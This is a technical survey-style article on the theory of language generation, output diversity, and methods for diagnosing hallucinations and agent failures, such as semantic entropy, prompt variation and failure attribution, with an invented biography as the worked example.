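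*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the result to every kind of generator. One of the paper's lists of candidates shows where the difficulty comes from. It contains the set of all integers and every set of the form "n and every integer above it".

The generator can easily stay valid here, because any number larger than those revealed so far is in the true set. To test breadth, suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The true set might be "0 and above", so a generator with breadth must eventually settle on exactly that set. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward until the generator settles on "−1 and above", then reveals −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the true set is all the integers, but each time the generator settled, it left out infinitely many negative ones.

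Relaxing the definition slightly doesn't help much. A generator that may miss any finite number of strings still fails for the regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with fixed memory can recognize. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) proves a similar limit and calls the trade-off inherent.

### Covering a fair share is possible

"Every valid string" is a lot to ask. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings of the true language in a fixed order and measure how many the generator produces over the whole game:

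share = (strings among the first n that the generator ever produces) / n

The lower density of a set of positive whole numbers is the lowest level that the set's share of the first n numbers keeps coming close to as n grows. The even numbers have a density of 1/2. The squares have a density of 0, although there are infinitely many, because their share shrinks toward 0, from 10 percent of the first hundred numbers to 0.1 percent of the first million.

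Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can end up with a density of 0. Kleinberg and Wei built one that always reaches at least 1/8 and still stops making errors. Later in 2025, they raised the guarantee to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*. No generator can guarantee more, even if it knows the true language from the start, because the adversary can always reveal the next unused string and so take about half of the strings. By this measure, a better method removed the trade-off.

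The positive and negative results are compatible because they measure different things. Kalavasis and colleagues consider what a generator could output at one moment, after training stops, while Kleinberg and Wei count everything it outputs over an endless game in which it keeps learning. Kleinberg and Wei also show that if a generator has to name a candidate at each step and generate from it, some lists force it to keep returning to candidates that cover almost none of the true language. A commercial model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so the first measure is the closer comparison, and a generator that stops learning while using one of these narrow candidates could have very little breadth.

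#### Gaps that an average hides

A generator with high density can also leave large gaps. Suppose it produces every positive whole number except for a short run starting at each power of two. It misses 11 numbers starting at 1,024, for example, and 21 starting at 1,048,576. Its density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. If each number stands for a string, and neighbouring strings are texts about similar things, a gap could be a whole subject, such as lichens.

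In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei require a generator to cover every large region well. For some countable lists of languages, every generator that eventually stops making errors fails this requirement because it has to leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) works out how much breadth a generator can guarantee. The generator loses strings because they become safe to generate only one layer at a time. The adversary starts with strings from a small candidate language, so the generator has to stay inside it. When the adversary reveals a string from outside, a new layer becomes safe, but the adversary has already taken one of its strings. From a layer with m strings, the generator gets at most m/2, rounded down. In a region of 12 strings, it can get six if they form two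 layers of six, four if they form four layers of three, and none if every string is its own layer.

When the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible guarantee for every candidate language at once. With two or more dimensions, this isn't always possible. Kleinberg and Wei construct a family in which one generator guarantees a density of 1/4 for a particular language, and another guarantees 1/2 for all the others. But if a single generator guarantees x for the particular language and y for the others, then x + y can't exceed 1/2. So a generator that guarantees the full 1/4 for the first can guarantee at most 1/4 for the others.

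#### Errors that never stop

Tolerating some errors might let a generator produce a broader range of outputs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a generator that can keep making errors forever, as long as they take up no more than a set share of its turns in the long run. For example, errors on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would never stop, but their share would shrink to zero. Allowing even errors this rare makes generation possible for some collections of languages where it would otherwise be impossible.

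Allowing more hallucination doesn't always increase breadth, however. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages that a generator can handle with finitely many errors and a density of 0, and prove that no amount of hallucination raises the density above 0. Such collections are uncountable, meaning their languages can't all be put in a numbered list. They are therefore further from practice, since all the languages that a computer program can recognize do fit in such a list.

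Mode collapse can make a model look more truthful than it is, because repeating a true statement lowers the error rate. If a chatbot states one true fact 90 times and makes ten different false claims, its error rate is 10 percent, but ten of its eleven distinct claims are false.

### From the game to real models

These theorems rule out certain general guarantees, but they don't predict how often a chatbot will hallucinate or how varied its answers will be. In the game, the generator must eventually succeed but has no deadline, it can't decline to answer, and the adversary may choose the worst possible order of examples. Real training text is messy, but nobody arranges it to defeat a particular model.

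The strict definition of breadth also fits real models badly. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so without truncation a language model can output any string. Under Kalavasis and colleagues' definition, such a model has perfect breadth and always hallucinates. Users care about which outputs are likely, and a definition based only on what is possible doesn't capture that.

The impossibility results assume that the generator sees only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it also sees invalid strings, labelled as such, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list. They take this as support for human feedback in post-training.

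The support is only partial because the theorem assumes a steady supply of invalid examples, whereas real feedback covers a tiny fraction of what a model could generate.

### Preferred answers and lost variety

Post-training often makes a model's output less varied. Feedback can rank a valid answer below another, so training on it can make good answers less likely along with bad ones.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the loss to "typicality bias", the tendency of human annotators to prefer familiar text. A small calculation shows how this could work. In a common form of post-training, the model earns a reward for preferred answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. Suppose several answers are equally good, but annotators give each a bonus of a times the logarithm of its original probability, and the penalty has strength b.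 The best strategy for the model is then:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a/b)

The biographies open with a birth 50 percent of the time, a discovery 30 percent and a death 20 percent. If a/b is 2, the shares become 78, 17 and 5 percent, and the effective number of openings falls from 2.8 to 1.9. The model loses variety without becoming more accurate. Raising the sampling temperature afterwards would restore some of that variety but also make unsuitable tokens more likely.

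Annotators' taste can't fully explain why models get repetitive, because it also happens on problems where software can check the answer. *PRISM* (2026) notes that models reuse the same solution patterns, which limits the benefit of sampling many attempts. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of including a right answer, but ten versions of the same idea may do little better than one.

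Reinforcement learning can make a model's responses less varied because it rewards only what the model happens to try. A method that the model uses in a tenth of its attempts has a 35 percent chance of not appearing in a set of ten, and training then can't reinforce it. The model's probabilities become concentrated on fewer options, which researchers measure as a loss of entropy. *PRISM* lists several countermeasures, including extra rewards for rare outcomes and for answers that differ in meaning. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that very high entropy produces random, unhelpful responses.

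Some of the lost variety is still in the model, and a different prompt can bring it out. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and software then draws one according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method's original prompt with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions that have many answers. The table shows the percentage of those answers that each prompt covered.

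| Answers allowed | Llama 8B, plain request | Llama 8B, Verbalized Sampling | GPT-4o, plain request | GPT-4o, Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 44 | 48 | 44 |
| 50 | 89 | 79 | 90 | 69 |
| 100 | 92 | 89 | 93 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 92 |

The plain request did better throughout. Asking for a list probably helps because the earlier answers are in the context, so the model can avoid repeating them. Results for jokes and stories may differ from those for simple questions, and the test doesn't compare models before and after post-training. But it suggests that users can get quite a lot of variety without retraining the model.

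### Copying and searching

Copying from a source can reduce hallucination but make the writing less original. Suppose a chatbot summarizes twenty facts from Ruth Oakshott's obituary, with an independent 5 percent risk of error for each fact it rewords. Quoting fifteen of them exactly raises the chance of an error-free summary from 36 to 77 percent, but most of the summary is then the journalist's prose.

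Strictly speaking, quoting the obituary counts as mimicry only if the obituary was also in the training data. A user who wanted a fresh account will be disappointed either way. Quoting also keeps the output faithful to the source without making it more accurate, so a misprinted birth year will be repeated. A chatbot can avoid much of the trade-off by copying names, dates and figures exactly and writing its own sentences around them. Software can check those details against the source, but it is harder to check whether the new sentences preserve the meaning.

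Search involves a different trade-off. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one contains the answer, but it also lengthens the context and may distract the model from the right passage. Suppose a single passage contains the answer 70 percent of the time and the model uses it correctly in 95 percent of those cases, so it gets about 67 percent of questions right. If ten passages contain the answer 92 percent of the time but the model uses it correctly in only 80 percent of those cases, accuracy rises to about 74 percent. If the figures for fifty passages are 95 and 65 percent, accuracy falls to about 62 percent.

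Those numbers are invented, and the real effect depends heavily on the model. Long inputs made Llama3-8B much worse at sums, but unrelated material barely affected GPT-5.5's performance on puzzles. The trade-off seems to be fading for unrelated filler. It may last longer for passages that resemble the right one, such as an obituary of another Oakshott.

### What declining to answer costs

A model that declines to answer when unsure will sometimes decline a question it would have got right. Suppose a model can predict exactly its chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. That chance is 95 percent for 60 of the questions, 60 percent for 20, and 20 percent for the other 20.

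| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Decline below 50 percent | 69 | 11 | 20 |
| Decline below 75 percent | 57 | 3 | 40 |

Moving from no threshold to 50 percent prevents 16 wrong answers but loses four right ones. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 percent prevents only eight more wrong answers and loses another 12 right ones, which may still be worthwhile in medicine but not in a pub quiz. A fixed model can eliminate its wrong answers without losing any right ones only if it can identify exactly which of its answers would be right.

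Long answers involve a similar trade-off. Spataru and colleagues ended each biography at its ideal stopping point, which improved accuracy but removed more than half of the correct facts. Some of that loss comes from the method, because cutting off the end removes true facts along with false ones. Removing doubtful facts one at a time could preserve more of the true ones.

A better model can decline more often and still answer more questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, Gemini 4 Carbon got slightly more questions right and far fewer wrong than GPT-5.5 had in April, although the questions had become harder. Claude Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Carbon, but some of its lead may come from guessing. If Carbon fully answered the questions it declined or answered only in part, and got a quarter of them right, it would roughly match Fable's accuracy.

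## Tests that tell the failures apart

A remedy that works on one failure but not on another can also serve as a test. If lowering the temperature removes the gibberish at the end of Ruth Oakshott's biography but not the false claim that she won a medal, the two faults probably have different causes. The tester changes one suspected cause, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the error goes away.

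One clean rerun proves little, because the output varies from run to run. If an error appears in 60 percent of runs, a single rerun has a 40 percent chance of coming out clean even if nothing has changed, while the chance of five clean reruns in a row is about 1 percent.

It also helps to try a change that shouldn't matter. In *From Architecture to Output*, a different false fact prevented later errors about as well as the correct one, so a test with only the correct fact would have overstated how much the fact's truth mattered.

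### Asking again

The easiest test is to ask the same question several times in separate chats. If the answers differ, the model's probability is split between them, and the original error came partly from random sampling. If the same wrong answer comes back every time, the cause is something that persists across chats, such as a falsehood in the training text or a misprint in a document that the user pasted into each one.

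Disagreement can have other causes too. "Where did Oakshott work?" has several right answers, and "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" look different to a program that compares text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by comparing meanings. They were looking for what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, because they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. Their method has four steps:

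1. Ask the model the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. A second language model checks whether each new answer implies the first answer in an existing group, and the reverse. If both hold, the answer joins that group. If it fits no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or just count the answers if the probabilities aren't available.
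4. Compute the entropy over the groups, where p is each group's share:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a chatbot answers "Where was Ruth Oakshott born?" with Leeds five times, Aberdeen three times and Durham twice:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats

Ten answers that all disagree have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, even if all ten are wrong. The calculation depends only on which answers agree, so it can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, such as a popular myth from its training text. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and think such errors need separate treatment.

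The tests covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions and simple maths, using open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79 percent of the time. The figure was 69 percent for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, and chance would give 50 percent. The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put these in different groups and flagged a confabulation.

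The biography test used 150 claims taken from what GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else online. A model turned each claim back into questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Regenerating whole sentences wouldn't have worked, because one version might cover a person's family and the next their job. Scores based on the repeated answers picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

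*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* has since called the method readily usable as a "safety gate" in clinical work. That seems too generous if the gate is used alone, because it would not catch a medical misconception that the model repeats every time.

### Asking in other words

A model that gives the same answer ten times to one wording of a question may still give a different answer to another wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* calls this prompt multiplicity and measures it in 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers made between 10 and 50 versions of each prompt by shuffling the answer options, changing the worked examples or paraphrasing the text. They counted an answer as persistent if two randomly chosen versions gave the same choice at least 80 percent of the time. A model that picks one option in 90 percent of versions and another in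 the rest just passes, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Accuracy stayed stable even though many answers changed. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35 percent of the questions right on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, and this varied by less than half a percentage point between versions, but its choice changed on about 60 percent of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its choice changed on only 31 percent. Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, while errors on Med-HALT depended much more on the version.

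The 60 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a question counts if even one of its 20 versions gets a different choice. A model that gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time would choose differently at least once in 20 versions on 46 percent of questions. The Med-HALT versions also differed only in the order of the options, so some of the changes may come from a preference for, say, the second option and have little to do with medicine. The study's division into persistent and varying errors is more informative than the 60 percent figure.

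The same study checked what hallucination detectors detect by comparing the average scores of four simple methods across the 16 models on three benchmarks. The scores differed significantly between persistent and varying answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy wasn't among the four methods, but it has the same blind spot. The comparison uses averages, so it doesn't measure how well a detector sorts individual answers.

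An answer that changes with the wording doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, as Ruscio and Thompson showed by changing only the prompt format.

### Lowering the temperature

If an error disappears at a low temperature, sampling an unlikely token probably caused it. This is the natural test for gibberish, stray words and broken formatting.

A low temperature can also hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose each birthplace is a single token with the probabilities from the earlier example. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares become about 66 percent for Leeds, 24 for Aberdeen and 11 for Durham. With greedy decoding, the answer is always Leeds. If Leeds is right, the wrong answers disappear, but the model has no more information than before. If Aberdeen had been the most probable answer, greedy decoding would have produced that error every time. It therefore makes sense to repeat the question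 at the usual temperature before lowering it.

An error that remains at temperature zero probably comes from the parameters or the context, unless it's a repetition loop, which low temperatures make more likely. Rounding on the server can still cause small differences between runs, so these differences don't rule out a lasting cause.

### Supplying a source

A false claim that goes away once the chatbot has a reliable document suggests weak grounding. Farquhar and colleagues found this effect so strong that they left out the passages that came with some of their questions. With the passages included, recent models made too few errors to study. This was about the easiest case, since the questions were short and the passages contained the answers.

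The document might help even if the chatbot doesn't use the facts in it, because any added text changes the context, and a change of format alone can fix some answers. Changing one detail in the document is a good check. If Oakshott's obituary gives the year as 1912, a tester can change it to 1917 and ask again. A chatbot that now answers 1917 is using the document. If it still answers 1912, it had probably already learned the year.

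It's better to paste the document in than to let software search for it. If the error remains after a search, the search may have failed, so the result is weak evidence about whether a good source would have helped. "Rethinking Hallucinations" also found that retrieval reduced errors overall but turned some persistent errors into varying ones. Different phrasings of one question brought back different documents, and the answers changed with them.

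### Restating what was lost

To test for drift, a researcher can cut the biography off just before "her native Aberdeen", insert a reminder that Oakshott was born in Leeds, and have the model continue. If the contradiction disappears, the model had probably stopped using the earlier passage. One objection to *The Hot Mess of AI* included a proposal to run the same test on agents that ignore an early safety warning.

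The reminder also supplies the answer, so it would help even a model that had never encountered Oakshott's birthplace. The result is evidence of drift only if the birthplace was already in the context. Any inserted sentence might also break up a pattern that was causing the error. A second run with an irrelevant reminder, such as the number of papers she published, can check for that.

If a reminder doesn't fix the problem, drift may still be the cause, because the model's earlier wrong answers can still lead to new errors. This probably happened in Laban and colleagues' split tasks.

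### Searching the training text

The test for mimicry is to search the training data for the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to check a reply of about 450 tokens against 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens).

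The software is fast because it sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. It then finds the longest exact match starting at each point in the reply, keeps the longest and rarest matches (about one for every 20 tokens), and shows the documents they came from. A match can't run past the end of a sentence, so a copied paragraph would appear as a series of matches, and the sign of copying is that they all lead to the same document.

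A match alone is weaker evidence. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an OLMo model solves a competition problem, and the tool finds that one line of its working, a calculation that ends in 210, appears word for word in the training data. The model may have memorized that line, but anyone who does the sum correctly would write much the same thing. Liu and colleagues warn that a match shouldn't count as a cause of the output, or as evidence that the output is true. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the match rate with that of similar text that the model wasn't trained on, which helps distinguish copying from predictable phrasing.

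Finding no match doesn't prove originality. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. In longer snippets, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

The larger obstacle is that most commercial developers keep their training data private. A user of a closed model can instead search the web for the suspicious paragraph. Finding Oakshott's obituary there would show that the paragraph isn't new, and a long exact match would be hard to explain by chance. But the match wouldn't show whether the model learned the text in training or found it with a search tool.

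### Diagnosing the biography

If each fault in Oakshott's biography has its usual cause, the five tests should give roughly these results:

| Test | Medal she never won | "Her native Aberdeen" | Copied paragraph | Gibberish at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The prize changes | The birthplace changes | The same wording returns | Different gibberish, or none |
| Lower the temperature | Some prize remains | Hard to predict | The same wording returns | Clears up |
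| Supply the obituary | Clears up | Clears up | The same wording returns | No effect |
| Restate the birthplace | No effect | Clears up | No effect | No effect |
| Search the training text | No match | No match | Long match | No match |

These are expected results, since the biography is invented. The pattern down a column matters more than any single cell. For example, the obituary should correct both the medal and the birthplace, and only restating the birthplace distinguishes the two errors.

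The sentence about Aberdeen could still be both a hallucination and a case of drift. If the records show that Oakshott was born in Leeds, as the opening says, then "her native Aberdeen" is false as well as inconsistent with the opening. Two more experiments can show how much each cause contributes.

The first test is to ask for her birthplace ten times, each in a new chat. If the answer is always Leeds, the model has the fact, and something about the long text caused the error. If the answers split five, three and two between three places, the model was uncertain from the start, and the correct birthplace in the opening was partly luck.

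The second test is to change the opening so that Oakshott comes from Hull, then regenerate the later passage, perhaps 20 times. If she now retires to "her native Hull", the model is following the opening. If Aberdeen keeps appearing, the later passage depends on what the model learned in training.

Both causes may well contribute. If the new chats split five, three and two, and Aberdeen also appears in six of the 20 later passages, the model has a weak tendency to say Aberdeen and doesn't use the opening reliably enough to override it. In that case both labels are correct, and fixing either fault would remove most of the errors. Restating the birthplace is the easier fix.

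### Finding the step where an agent failed

Readers can see where Oakshott's biography goes wrong, but an agent's log may run to more than a hundred steps, and the visible failure may come long after the mistake that caused it. This makes it hard to tell which step to change.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the decisive error in a failed run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts labelled 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in about 84 hours in total. They read the logs and discussed doubtful cases, so the labels are informed judgements about what a correction would have done. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the cases.

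GPT-4o named the responsible agent correctly 53.5 percent of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was better at finding the exact step when it read the log one step at a time, but it got only 14.2 percent right, barely above the roughly 11.6 percent that random guesses would average over the same conditions. On the longest logs, accuracy was close to zero.

Newer models haven't solved this on their own. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models whole logs from the same set. The models found the exact step in 14.7 to 17.9 percent of cases. With DeFA, the method the paper introduces, the same models reached 48.9 to 52.7 percent. DeFA maps which steps used the results of which others, marks suspicious steps, traces their effects forward, and then has a model choose the step at fault. In one run, an agent fetched a table of films, a second agent overlooked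 an entry, and a later step reported five matches when there were six. DeFA correctly identified the second agent's comparison as the source of the error.

DeFA's advantage mostly disappears if answers within three steps of the right place count as correct. By that measure, it scored 69 to 72 percent, and whole-log prompting scored 61 to 73 percent. A developer who plans to read that part of the log anyway may not need DeFA's more elaborate method.

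Deng and colleagues also used 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so an actual intervention supports the labels. DeFA found the exact step in 76 to 80 percent of these runs but named the type of failure correctly in at most 41 percent. Even a tool that finds the right step usually can't identify the type of mistake, at least with this benchmark's long list of types.

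Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs, so the wording alone must have been enough to identify it. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 66 percent of inserted errors and 20 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of inserted errors and 55 percent of natural ones. Part of that contrast may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures in AFTraj were inserted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work.

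People with different perspectives can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has models rank the possible steps.

The most direct way to find which step caused a failure is to change a step and run the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this repeatedly and measures how much the outcomes shift. In an artificial system where two steps caused the failure together, the method assigned them scores of 0.44 and 0.45 out of a total of 0.91, and a third, harmless step almost nothing. A log from real work is harder to replay because, if the agent has already issued a refund or deleted a file, the rerun needs a simulated copy of everything the agent touched.
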